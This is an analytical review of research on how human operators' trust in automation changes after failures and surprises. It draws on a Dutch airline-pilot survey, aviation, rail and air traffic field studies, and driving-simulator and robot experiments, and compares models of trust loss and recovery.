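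The mean is unreliable because a few pilots with very recent surprises can raise it a lot. A pilot whose surprise happened on the latest flight has an N of 1, which the formula converts to one surprise on every flight. The 2 in the formula is also doubtful. It would be right if surprises came at regular intervals, but if they come at random, the average time back to the last surprise equals the average gap between surprises, so there is no reason to double it.

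A cruder calculation gets closer to the published figure. Pilots made an average of 22.8 flights a month, or about 274 a year, and their last surprise was an average of 71 flights ago. Dividing 274 by 71 gives nearly four surprises a year, or about two if one keeps the doubling. Three a year is a sensible figure to use, though pilots differ a lot.

At any of these rates, very few pilots can have been describing their first surprise. A pilot with 7,500 hours has probably been flying for at least eight years, and at three surprises a year would have had at least 24. One more should change that pilot's opinion of the automation less than a first surprise changes a beginner's. The survey is therefore good evidence about experienced users who already know that their system does odd things, but poor evidence about people who expect a system to be perfect and then see it go wrong. The pilots with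 the fewest hours come closest to the second group, but De Boer and Dekker do not break down the trust answers by experience.

### Mostly harmless events

About 90% of the surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, which is a position, speed or configuration that reduces safety margins. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimate that once every one to three years a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

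Other researchers have cited the findings on the frequency and severity of automation surprises more often than those on trust. Scopus lists 59 citations for the article on frequency and severity and nine for *Models of Automation Surprise*. Landman (2017), for example, cites the survey when noting that surprises seem frequent but are usually inconsequential.

The 59% is less remarkable given how mild the events were. It would be strange if trust fell much after a pilot was puzzled for a second, pressed a button and carried on. Nine in ten events were harmless, even though the sample was probably more severe than ordinary flying, because people forget small surprises first and the "last" one they recall may have been the last that made an impression.

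The published results don't show what happened to trust in the other tenth, which comes to at most about 18 events. Seventeen pilots gave a trust score of 4 or higher. They could be almost the same pilots who had the serious surprises, in which case a serious surprise nearly always greatly reduces trust, or the two groups could have nobody in common. The questionnaire asked each pilot to rate the consequences of the last surprise on a six-point scale, from no consequences to a damaged aircraft, and to rate the change in trust after the same event. De Boer and Dekker did not publish a table of one rating against the other, which would show how far the two groups overlap. With so few serious events the answer would be rough, but it would still be more informative about the integrated model than the overall 59%.

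### What the pilots blamed

The questionnaire listed nine possible causes, plus a space for others. Pilots could tick as many as applied, and the 180 pilots gave 315 answers. De Boer and Dekker report that 63% of events involved a system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input, and 19% a lack of knowledge of the aircraft's systems. They say pilots mentioned too much trust or complacency in "only" 38 cases (12%) and a lack of situation awareness in 25 (8%). They conclude that ignorance matters more than overtrust, as the sensemaking model predicts.

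These percentages have different bases. Thirty-eight is 12% of the 315 answers but 21% of the 180 events. The 63% for malfunction must be a share of events, because 63% of 315 would be 198 pilots, more than the number who described a surprise.

De Boer and Dekker never state the base for the 24% and the 19%, but these are probably shares of the 180 events rather than of the 315 answers. If they were shares of answers, the five causes named above would account for at least 310 of them, leaving at most five for the other four causes on the list and "other" combined. Shares of events would leave about 60 answers, which is much more plausible. The caption to the chart of causes says that the total exceeds 100%, as it would for shares of events but not for shares of answers.

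| Cause | Published figure | Share of the 180 events | Average rating for surprises in general (1 = never, 6 = very often) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | 63% | Not given |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | Probably 24% | 3.4 |
| Too much trust, or complacency | 12% (38 mentions) | 21% | 2.9 |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | Probably 19% | 3.1 |
| Lack of situation awareness | 8% (25 mentions) | 14% | 2.6 |

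On the same base, too much trust has 38 mentions and lack of knowledge about 34. The difference is far too small to mean anything, but the published figures had made lack of knowledge look well ahead. When pilots rated surprises in general, lack of knowledge did come out ahead, but only by 0.2 on a six-point scale, which is weak grounds for choosing between theories.

Wrong manual input does not help to decide between the models either, because a pilot may press the wrong button through inattention or because they do not know what it does. De Boer and Dekker had said beforehand that lack of knowledge was the answer that would favour the sensemaking model. They grouped manual input with it only when discussing the results.

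### Was "malfunction" really misunderstanding?

The argument about causes therefore depends on how the 63% is interpreted. De Boer and Dekker cite strict certification as their reason for attributing these answers to a lack of understanding of the system. Their interpretation makes lack of knowledge by far the most common cause, although only about one pilot in five mentioned it.

Pilots misunderstand their automation often enough that some could mistake its normal behaviour for a malfunction. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017) asked airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had surprised a crew. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the scenario, and fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots with more flight hours or more experience of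 automation did no better.

De Boer and Dekker also argue that surprises are more common at higher levels of automation, where it is harder to form an accurate mental model. Their own survey provides mixed evidence for this. De Boer and Hurts list the complexity of the flight mode among the factors that make surprises more common. But Hurts and De Boer report that the first analysis of the data, in 2014, found no significant correlation between the level of automation and the frequency of surprises, and their own analysis found no significant overall effect. About two-thirds of the surprises happened while the FMS was controlling both the route and the altitude or the aircraft was in approach mode, but airliners probably spend most of their time flying that way.

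The bigger problem is that De Boer and Dekker treat the pilots' answers inconsistently. They correct the pilots' account when they attribute reported malfunctions to lack of knowledge, but take it at face value when they count only 38 mentions of too much trust. Pilots could tick both malfunction and lack of knowledge, and at least 78 of the roughly 113 who ticked malfunction did not tick lack of knowledge. Pilots may not realise that they lack knowledge, but people who have stopped paying attention tend not to realise that either, so a pilot could mistake either ignorance or complacency for a malfunction. If De Boer and Dekker treated all the pilots' explanations with the same suspicion, the reported causes would favour neither model.

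The malfunction answers also bear on trust, in a way that De Boer and Dekker do not discuss. About 113 of the 180 pilots blamed a malfunction and 106 reported no change in trust. These add up to 219, so at least 39 pilots did both. If those pilots meant that something on the aircraft was broken, they believed they had seen a failure and still reported no loss of trust. Whether they were right about the fault does not matter here, since trust depends on what the pilot believes. If they only meant that the aircraft had done something they did not want, they may not have considered the event a failure, and their steady trust is much less surprising. A follow-up question about whether anything had needed repair would have helped to separate the two.

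## Other evidence from pilots and operators at work

The Dutch survey is unusual because it asked pilots whether one event had changed their trust. Most other field studies record either what operators think of their automation in general or what they do when it malfunctions. Their results fit the Dutch finding fairly well, since people who have worked with automation for years tend to know its faults, approve of it and keep using it. But these studies don't show how much a single failure reduces trust, and some operators who keep using automation say they don't trust it.

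### Surprised pilots who still approve

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was the first highly automated aircraft most of them had flown. They were enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors.

About ten years later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large US airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1999), using 15 of Wiener's 36 statements and one of their own. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and received 562 usable responses. Pilots rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for "there are still things that happen that surprise me" was 3.37, so even pilots with about 3,000 hours in automated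 aircraft tended to agree with it. The statement that automation helps them get the job done had the highest average rating of the 16, at 3.84.

Hutchins and colleagues also looked at which answers went together. Pilots differed most in how comfortable they were with automation overall. The next main difference was a pattern in which pilots reported being surprised by automation and not understanding some modes, but also said it helped them stay ahead of the aircraft. Hutchins and colleagues called this "automation as magic", because such a pilot believes that the system works well but does not know why.

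Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation and agreed less that it surprised them. If each surprise permanently reduced trust, one would expect these pilots to be less comfortable. But this was a comparison of different pilots at one time, and those who disliked the aircraft may have moved to another type. Age may also matter, since Leadens (2020), in *Pilot Perception Of Automation Use*, found in an online survey that younger generations of pilots reported more trust in automation. Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, came closer to tracking change by surveying pilots on the first day of training for an automated aircraft, three or four months after the training, and after about a year of flying it. They found positive attitudes, partly, they thought, because the automation had proved itself to sceptical pilots, but they did not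 isolate the effect of any one surprise.

The research group behind the 1998 survey later doubted that such answers closely reflect experience. For *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, they interviewed pilots who were about to learn to fly the Airbus A320, some of whom had never flown an automated airliner. The pilots already shared the beliefs that automation makes flying easier, that skills get rusty and that modes are confusing. The researchers used these beliefs to predict, for ten survey statements, whether the answers would cluster around one opinion or split into two camps. They count nine of the predictions as correct.

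That is less impressive than it sounds, because they already had the survey answers and counted a slight split as a success. Still, they point out that being surprised suggests a lack of understanding, which pilots are reluctant to admit. Some pilots in the Dutch survey may similarly have reported unchanged trust because it seemed the professional answer.

A survey from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is the closest parallel to the Dutch result. Kappenberger and Stepniczka (2012), in *HMIAC*, asked airline pilots whether they trusted their cockpit systems and whether those systems had ever misled them. Of the 125 pilots who started the 122-question survey, 76 finished, and the published results cover 74, mostly Germans. More than 90% trusted the systems, although 80% of the Boeing pilots and 53% of the Airbus pilots had seen incorrect instrument readings, and about six in ten had seen a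 warning system activate inappropriately.

Of the 35 Boeing pilots, 33 trusted the systems and 28 had seen incorrect readings, so at least 26 trusted the systems despite having seen incorrect readings. This is stronger than much of the Dutch evidence because an incorrect reading is a failure, not just a surprise. But we can't tell from this whether those pilots had trusted the systems even more before. Their trust was also limited in unexpected, unknown or critical situations, where nearly 90% of pilots said they mostly trusted their own assessment, while close to 70% relied on information from the systems.

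Pilots are much less sure about artificial intelligence. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 220 pilots, conducted between November 2024 and August 2025, on how much they trusted AI to assist with their tasks. About 52% trusted it, 29% were neutral and 19% did not trust it. Only 17% would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's. The survey's introduction gave ground-proximity warnings, which airliners have had for decades, as an example of simple AI, so pilots may have had very different technologies in mind.

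Miller and colleagues write that 73% of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions and that 71% believe it is safe and reliable. These figures include neutral answers; without them, the shares are about 35% and 33%. They also describe an "erosion of trust", but they have no earlier measurement for comparison. Their survey could serve as a baseline for later ones. It also suggests that pilots may trust familiar automation with known faults more than newer technology, though the German and AI surveys used different questions and samples.

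### What crews did next

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the ASRS incident database for airline crews' reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. They found 558, of which 234 described a surprise. In 200 of these, they could tell how much automation the crew used before and after the surprise. Crews kept the same level in 48% of these cases and took manual control in 45%.

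After a surprise, crews were more likely to keep using lateral navigation (LNAV) than vertical navigation (VNAV). When VNAV was on at the time of the surprise, 32% of crews continued with it and 42% flew by hand. When LNAV was on, 56% continued with it and 22% flew by hand. Crews may trust VNAV less, or they may have less time to sort out a problem with altitude than one with direction.

None of this measures trust. In 11 of the surprises the autopilot had disconnected itself, so the crew had to fly by hand. Other crews may have taken over briefly, fixed the programming and trusted the system as much as before. The reports also end with the event, so they don't show whether the crew used the same mode on the next flight.

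Trippe and Mauro's findings help explain why a surprise might not affect trust. Of the 213 surprises with an identifiable trigger, pilots' own actions triggered 66%, and the automation or another aircraft system triggered 24%. In about half of the pilot-triggered cases, the crew were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. The large share triggered by pilots gives some support to De Boer and Dekker's view that many of the "malfunctions" in the Dutch survey were misunderstandings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because crews who blamed a faulty component rarely reported what the mechanics found.

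The ASRS reports are also a reason to doubt the Dutch figures for who notices a surprise. No Dutch pilot said that air traffic control had noticed it, but in the ASRS reports controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of all cases and 69% of deviations from course. ASRS probably overstates the controllers' share, since a call from a controller gives a crew a good reason to file a report, but zero still looks too low for surprises in general.

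Pilots can also keep using automation they distrust. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline, 105 of whom answered an open question about their general attitudes to automation. About 16% of those 105 mentioned trust. One wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it." Another pilot assumed that the autopilot would fail to level off at the selected altitude, and one very rarely used VNAV for descents. Many checked the automation more closely where they expected errors, particularly during mode changes.

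A few written comments can't show how common this attitude is, but pilots who hold it could truthfully have answered "no change" in the Dutch survey because their trust was already low.

### Living with false alarms

Air traffic controllers' computers issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. These alerts are wrong far more often than an autopilot is. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of them false. They were looking for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms ignore true ones or respond to them late.

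At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it slowly, and aircraft did not lose required separation more often. If a false-alarm rate of nearly half does not make controllers slower, one more false alarm probably won't either.

These responses don't show that the controllers trusted the alerts. They often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic for themselves. Checking an alert on the radar screen also takes only moments, and ignoring a true one could be disastrous, so it makes sense to look every time, even if half the alerts are false. Wickens and colleagues measured responses, not attitudes, and compared false-alarm rates across only five facilities.

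An unnecessary activation is more intrusive when the system takes control of the aircraft, as the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system does in F-16 fighters. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up without any action by the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) attributes test pilots' trust in the system to an algorithm designed to avoid nuisance activations, an escape manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

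The designers had thus tried to remove the errors before most pilots could encounter them, so the case is better evidence about preventing a loss of trust than about recovering from one. The study was also qualitative and did not examine how trust affected pilots' use of the system. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* reports a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service in 2014, when they had had little time to experience its mistakes. It found support for a model linking pilots' use of the system to how useful and easy to use they consider it.

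### Rail signallers and understanding

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, measured both trust and behaviour in 21 British rail signallers. All had at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting, which sets routes for trains according to the timetable. The system does not indicate which route it will set next. Signallers watch it and can step in to set a route first or block the automation on a section of track.

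An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and noted every five seconds what they were doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening. Afterwards they rated 19 statements about the system. Their overall trust was neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. All agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Yet a signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 sessions. Most had apparently learned where the system was weak and used it accordingly, which looks like good calibration rather than trust or distrust of the whole system.

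Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least at similar workstations. Those who intervened least trusted the system more and said they understood it better. Understanding separated the two groups more clearly than the system's reliability or competence did, although laboratory studies have usually found that reliability and competence matter most. The study found no relation between the signallers' trust and how much they monitored.

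Understanding plausibly matters, but the evidence for ranking it first is weak. The study compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened often. It made 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements and three kinds of activity, and about three would reach statistical significance by chance. Nine did, so some of the differences are probably real, but those on understanding were only slightly clearer than the one on reliability. Competence may also have seemed unimportant because the signallers largely agreed about it, and a shared belief can't explain why some people intervene more than others. One signaller, observed on two trouble-free days at the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

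It is also unclear whether signallers who understand the system see less need to step in, or whether those who let it run get more chances to learn what it does.

Mauro and colleagues found a similar pattern among airline pilots. Those who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations of automation surprises. When asked why an aircraft had overshot the radio beam to the runway, 83% of pilots gave only explanations that named an accurate cause, compared with 21% for a missed altitude restriction in VNAV. (These percentages come from the paper's results table. The 19% and 86% in its abstract are numbers of pilots, not percentages.) Crews in the incident reports also gave up VNAV more readily than LNAV. Pilots may be quicker to abandon a mode they can't explain, though VNAV is also more complex, and its errors can quickly take an aircraft to the wrong altitude.

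### The missing measurement

Field studies involve people who rarely take part in laboratory experiments. The signallers had used their system for years, and many of the pilots had thousands of hours in automated aircraft. Their mistakes could kill people or end a career, and most of them met failures only as often as they occur in real work. They could also rely on automation in part, by choosing a simpler mode or overriding one decision. As Balfe and colleagues point out, experiments often let participants only turn automation on or off.

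Surveys of pilots at work lack experimental control because researchers do not assign automation surprises at random. The pilots who have the most surprises may differ from the rest in experience, in the routes they fly or in how much automation they use. Those who lost all trust may have changed aircraft, retired or stopped using the mode in question. Surveys then miss them or record them as satisfied users of the automation they still use, so the remaining operators may look more forgiving than the original group was.

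The studies also measure different things:

| Study | Concerns particular events | Measures trust or attitudes | Records behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch survey | Yes | Yes, afterwards | No |
| Hutchins and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Kappenberger and Stepniczka | No | Yes | No |
| Miller and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Trippe and Mauro | Yes | No | Yes, from crews' own reports |
| Wickens and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, from radar tracks |
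| Balfe and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, by observation |

None of them measured trust just before a failure, so they cannot show how far it fell. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year study that could fill this gap by tracking how F-16 pilots' trust in the collision avoidance system develops as they use it. Airlines could do something similar at little cost. Their pilots return for training regularly, so instructors could collect a trust rating for each main mode at every visit, and researchers could compare the ratings from before and after any surprise the pilot reports.

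## How trust falls and recovers in experiments

Experimenters can decide when automation fails and ask people how much they trust it just before and just after, which none of the field studies did. In most of these experiments, average trust drops after a failure and rises again while the automation works. The size and duration of the drop vary widely. A small or short-lived drop would leave a pilot in the Dutch survey little to report three weeks later.

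### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray (1992), one of the two studies behind Parasuraman and Manzey's claim about single failures, used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill microbes. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could work each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 60 trials over three days, ten of them for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust had been rising gently, and it fell substantially after each fault.

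The instructions told participants to judge the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability as well as by their faith and trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that this could have encouraged people to make their trust ratings follow performance.

Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings, which they called a trust transfer function. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2∗R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is:

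> T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

- **T** is trust, from 1 to 10. T(t) is trust on the current trial and T(t−1) is trust on the one before, so a little over half of any rise or fall carries over.
- **F** is the size of the fault, meaning how far the pump strayed from the operator's setting. It is 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.
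- **P** is the plant's performance, as a percentage of the best possible.

The previous fault has a plus sign in the equation because the previous trust rating already includes the full drop in trust from that fault, and this term adds part of the drop back.

When the plant runs without faults at 80% performance, the equation's trust rating settles at 9.1. A 35% fault that also cuts performance to 70% lowers trust to 5.5. If everything then works again, trust rises to 8.4 on the next trial and 8.7 on the one after. If the fault continues, trust falls more and more slowly and levels off at 3.8, so about two-thirds of the eventual loss comes on the first bad trial.

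The equation therefore describes a large drop in trust that mostly disappears after one good trial. It includes nothing earlier than the previous trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, which is a fair reason to leave them out. But without them, the equation predicts that a given fault lowers trust by the same amount after ten good trials as after ten thousand. Lee and Moray's participants were inexperienced, so their data could not show whether that holds for someone who has used a system for years.

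### First and second failures

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared a first failure with a second. Eighty-eight engineering students, in four groups of 22, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a part broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and repaired it if the student agreed. The students had already practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis.

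Two groups saw the aid fail only once, at the end of the session, after five correct diagnoses in one group and 20 in the other. The remaining two groups got a wrong diagnosis first, then five or 20 correct ones, and then a second wrong one. The results on trust come from the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses.

Without an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the failure at the end. With an early failure, trust dropped sharply, recovered slowly and never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it considerably again, but by less than the first. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure, though the students kept checking the aid closely even after their trust had recovered.

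The students rated their trust only between blocks and at the end, so those with an early failure had seen five correct diagnoses before they next gave a rating. Their trust was still well down by then, and the immediate drop was probably larger than the recorded one. The smaller drop after the second failure is harder to explain. The students may have learned to expect mistakes, or their trust may have had less room to fall because it was already lower.

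Reichenbach and colleagues say the slow recovery agrees with Lee and Moray's results, but Lee and Moray's equation implies a much faster recovery. The tasks may explain the difference. An operator can see at once that a pump is following its setting again, but a correct diagnosis of one fault is weak evidence that the next diagnosis will be correct.

Yang and colleagues compared the effects of failures and successes in more detail. They asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with suggestions from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 rounds, participants learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust by marking a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. A wrong suggestion lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, depending partly on how the participant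 had answered.

One failure lowered trust nearly three times as much as one success raised it. On these averages, trust should hold steady if the aid is right a little under three-quarters of the time, fall if it is worse and rise if it is better. At the end, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

These drops are far smaller than those Lee and Moray found. The participants knew beforehand that the aid made mistakes, and they saw at least four in about ten minutes, so one more gave them little new information. But rarer failures can have small effects too. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports an experiment in which people judged simulated X-ray scans with help that was either always right or right 90% of the time. Those who had seen it fail trusted it less, but the difference accounted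 for only about 2.5% of the variation in trust.

### A car that stops at the roadside

Two driving-simulator experiments in Germany tracked trust before and after a malfunction. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove them along a motorway and overtook other vehicles seven times. The simulation paused after each manoeuvre so they could rate their trust on a seven-point scale. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

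That group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06. It rose to 5.74 after the next successful manoeuvre and was 5.99 by the seventh. The group without a malfunction reached 5.72, so the malfunction seems to have had no lasting effect.

The same drivers also received take-over requests, in which the car asks the driver to take control because it has reached a design limit. Such a request is not an automation failure, but trust still dipped after the first one, then recovered. Trust fell again after a second request near the end of the experiment and did not recover before it finished.

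The second experiment, with 47 participants, dropped the take-over requests and tested whether advance information would help. About half the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they practised one such stop. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

| Drivers who had a malfunction | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
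|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, little information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, detailed information (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust hardly changed among the informed drivers, and hearing about the weakness had not noticeably lowered their initial trust. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop. The researchers also tested each group's ratings separately and did not compare the drops directly.

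The informed drivers had both an explanation and a practice stop, so either could have protected their trust. In the first experiment, everyone had also practised a malfunction, but without learning its cause, and trust still fell by 0.63 when the car stopped on the motorway. The explanation therefore probably protected the informed drivers' trust more than the practice did. A pilot who already knows why the FMS turns the aircraft back is in much the same position as those drivers.

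Explanations can also help trust recover. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants' trust fell after a robot did something to break it, whether or not the robot then explained itself. Four ratings later, trust averaged 7.89 among participants who had heard an explanation, nearly its earlier level, and 6.21 among those who had not.

### Take-over requests and repeated failures

Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, tested whether drivers lose as much trust in a car that correctly hands over control as in one that misses a hazard. If they do, they must be reacting to the interruption as well as to the error. Each participant took seven drives, and the automation was perfect in six. In the fourth drive, it met a critical hazard and either avoided it, asked the driver to take over or failed to notice it. A review of earlier work in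 *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, by Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), reports that trust fell significantly after both the take-over request and the malfunction in a Mishler and Chen study with the same three conditions and 122 participants.

Other studies suggest that people get used to take-over requests. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hergeth and colleagues in which the first request had a strong negative effect on trust, but trust then rose from the first request to the eighth. It also cites *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues), which tested 20 drivers. Those whose first drive had no requests did not lose trust when their second drive included them. These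 results fit poorly with the lasting drop in trust after the second request in Germany, but the drivers there had very little time to recover.

The evidence on whether the first failure reduces trust the most is also mixed. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most after a robot's first failure and less after later ones, as it did among the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study. Trust in the construction robot in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) did not follow this pattern. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot delivered its materials, dropped to 57.0 when it failed, and returned to 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face. In the next task, trust fell from 74.2 after a success to 54.1 after a failure. The second drop (20.1 points) was about as large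 as the first (19.5). The apology and the success between the two failures may have restored expectations enough to make the second failure just as disappointing.

Failures damage trust more when there is little good performance between them. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 50 people who each took four short drives in a simulator. In every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Average trust was 4.66 after drives with an on-screen warning and 3.90 after drives without one. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the session to 28% afterwards.

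Trust collapsed, which was reasonable because the car had failed in all four drives. The participants never had a period of good driving like the one that restored trust in Germany. There was also no comparison group whose car drove well, so some of the change could have come from spending over an hour in a simulator.

### When trust does not come back

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. The researchers' Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab reports that, unexpectedly, this group's trust fell throughout and never recovered.

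The lab suggests that people decided early on that the aid was not worth considering and stopped checking whether it was right. That was sensible, because the aid's recommendations were at first no better than chance. The researchers also did not tell participants how well they or the aid were doing, so anyone who had stopped paying attention to the aid could not find out that it had improved.

Ayoub and colleagues' own experiment supports this explanation. They showed 42 students videos of a self-driving car. Some students first saw ten videos in which the car always failed, and others saw ten in which it always succeeded. All the students then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times. Their trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's actual accuracy, even after the run of ten failures. Unlike Rittenberg and colleagues' participants, these students saw how each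 situation ended.

Good performance therefore seems to restore trust only if people notice it. Pilots usually do, since they can see whether the aircraft follows its route and levels off at the right altitude. But a pilot who stops using a mode after a surprise has no chance to see it work.

### The laboratory beside the cockpit

The experiments differ from the Dutch survey in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

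| Study | People | Failures or surprises | When they rated trust | Average loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Novices, over three days | Faults on 2 of 60 trials | After each trial | About a third of the scale for the largest fault, by their equation |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Engineering students, about two hours with the aid | 1 wrong diagnosis in 21, or 2 in 22 | Every half hour | Sharp, and smaller the second time |
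| Yang and colleagues | Young adults, half an hour | 10% to 30% of suggestions | After each round | 4% to 5% of the scale |
| German driving experiments | Mostly young drivers, one session | One malfunction on the motorway | After each manoeuvre | 8% to 11% of the scale without an explanation |
| Dutch survey | Airline pilots, median 7,500 hours | About three surprises a year | About three weeks later, for the median pilot | About 17% of the scale |

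The last entry resolves much of the apparent conflict. Experimenters usually report the average change in trust, while De Boer and Dekker emphasize the share of pilots who reported no change. The average Dutch answer, between 1.8 and 1.9, is a loss of about 17% of the scale, larger than in the German experiments.

The scales are not equivalent, because the pilots could not report a gain in trust and their strongest answer, "much less trust", need not mean no trust. But an average can fall clearly when a minority lose trust and the rest do not change. There are signs of this in the laboratory experiments too. In Yang and colleagues' data, the differences between participants were about as large as the average drop, so some people's trust must have barely changed. In the construction experiment, participants' trust ratings varied most just after the failures. If experimenters also published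 the share of participants whose rating did not fall, their results would be much easier to compare with the 59%.

The events also differed. The experimenters built real errors into their systems, while many of the Dutch pilots may have been describing automation that worked as designed. Pilots who understood the cause of a surprise were like the informed German drivers, whose trust barely changed. The difference in events cannot be the whole explanation, because take-over requests lowered trust even though nothing had failed.

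The time since the failure probably matters too. Trust in the German car recovered after one good manoeuvre, and trust in the spacecraft's aid after about 20 correct diagnoses. Raeth and Reising used an extended version of Lee and Moray's equation to simulate a combat mission in which a pilot's decision aid fails twice, for five minutes each time. Trust falls below half its maximum, then returns to 90% within about 20 minutes of the second failure. No pilots took part, so the simulation shows only what the equation implies. The median Dutch pilot had made 20 flights between the surprise and the survey. If real pilots behaved like the simulated one, their trust would have recovered long before the survey, and some of them may then have reported no change.

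Experience is the hardest difference to assess. Guo and Yang, in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), argue that trust stabilises as people keep using the same system, which Lee and Moray's equation does not capture. Their model works like a weighted tally of successes and failures, where trust is the share made up of successes. Suppose a failure counts three times as much as a success, which is close to the ratio Yang and colleagues found. If a student starts with one unit of doubt and sees 20 successes, trust is at 95%, and one failure cuts it to 83%. For a pilot with 2,700 uneventful flights and 24 surprises, one more surprise cuts trust from 97.4% to 97.3%, which is far too small a change to show on a six-point scale.

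If the tally is roughly right, experience alone could explain why most pilots reported no change in trust. Lee and Moray's equation, however, implies that experience makes no difference. The experiments cannot show which is right, because their participants had used the automation for a few days at most.

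## Why some failures cost more trust than others

Guo and Yang's weighted count of successes and failures implies that one failure should matter less to a veteran than to a beginner. A simpler, unweighted count can be used to calculate how much the failure should lower each operator's estimate of reliability. But people rarely keep such a count, and how much trust they lose also depends on the harm the failure does and how they explain it.

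### What one failure adds to the evidence

Suppose an operator starts with no idea how reliable a system is and considers every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely. As the operator sees the system work or fail, some figures become more plausible than others. The average of all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is, comes to:

> estimated reliability = (1 + successes) / (2 + uses)

The extra 1 and 2 represent the starting ignorance, as if the operator had already seen one success and one failure.

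| Experience so far | Estimated reliability | After one more failure or surprise | Estimated failure or surprise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 uses, no failures | 91.7% | 84.6% | Rises from 8.3% to 15.4% |
| 5,000 uses, no failures | 99.98% | 99.96% | Rises from 0.02% to 0.04% |
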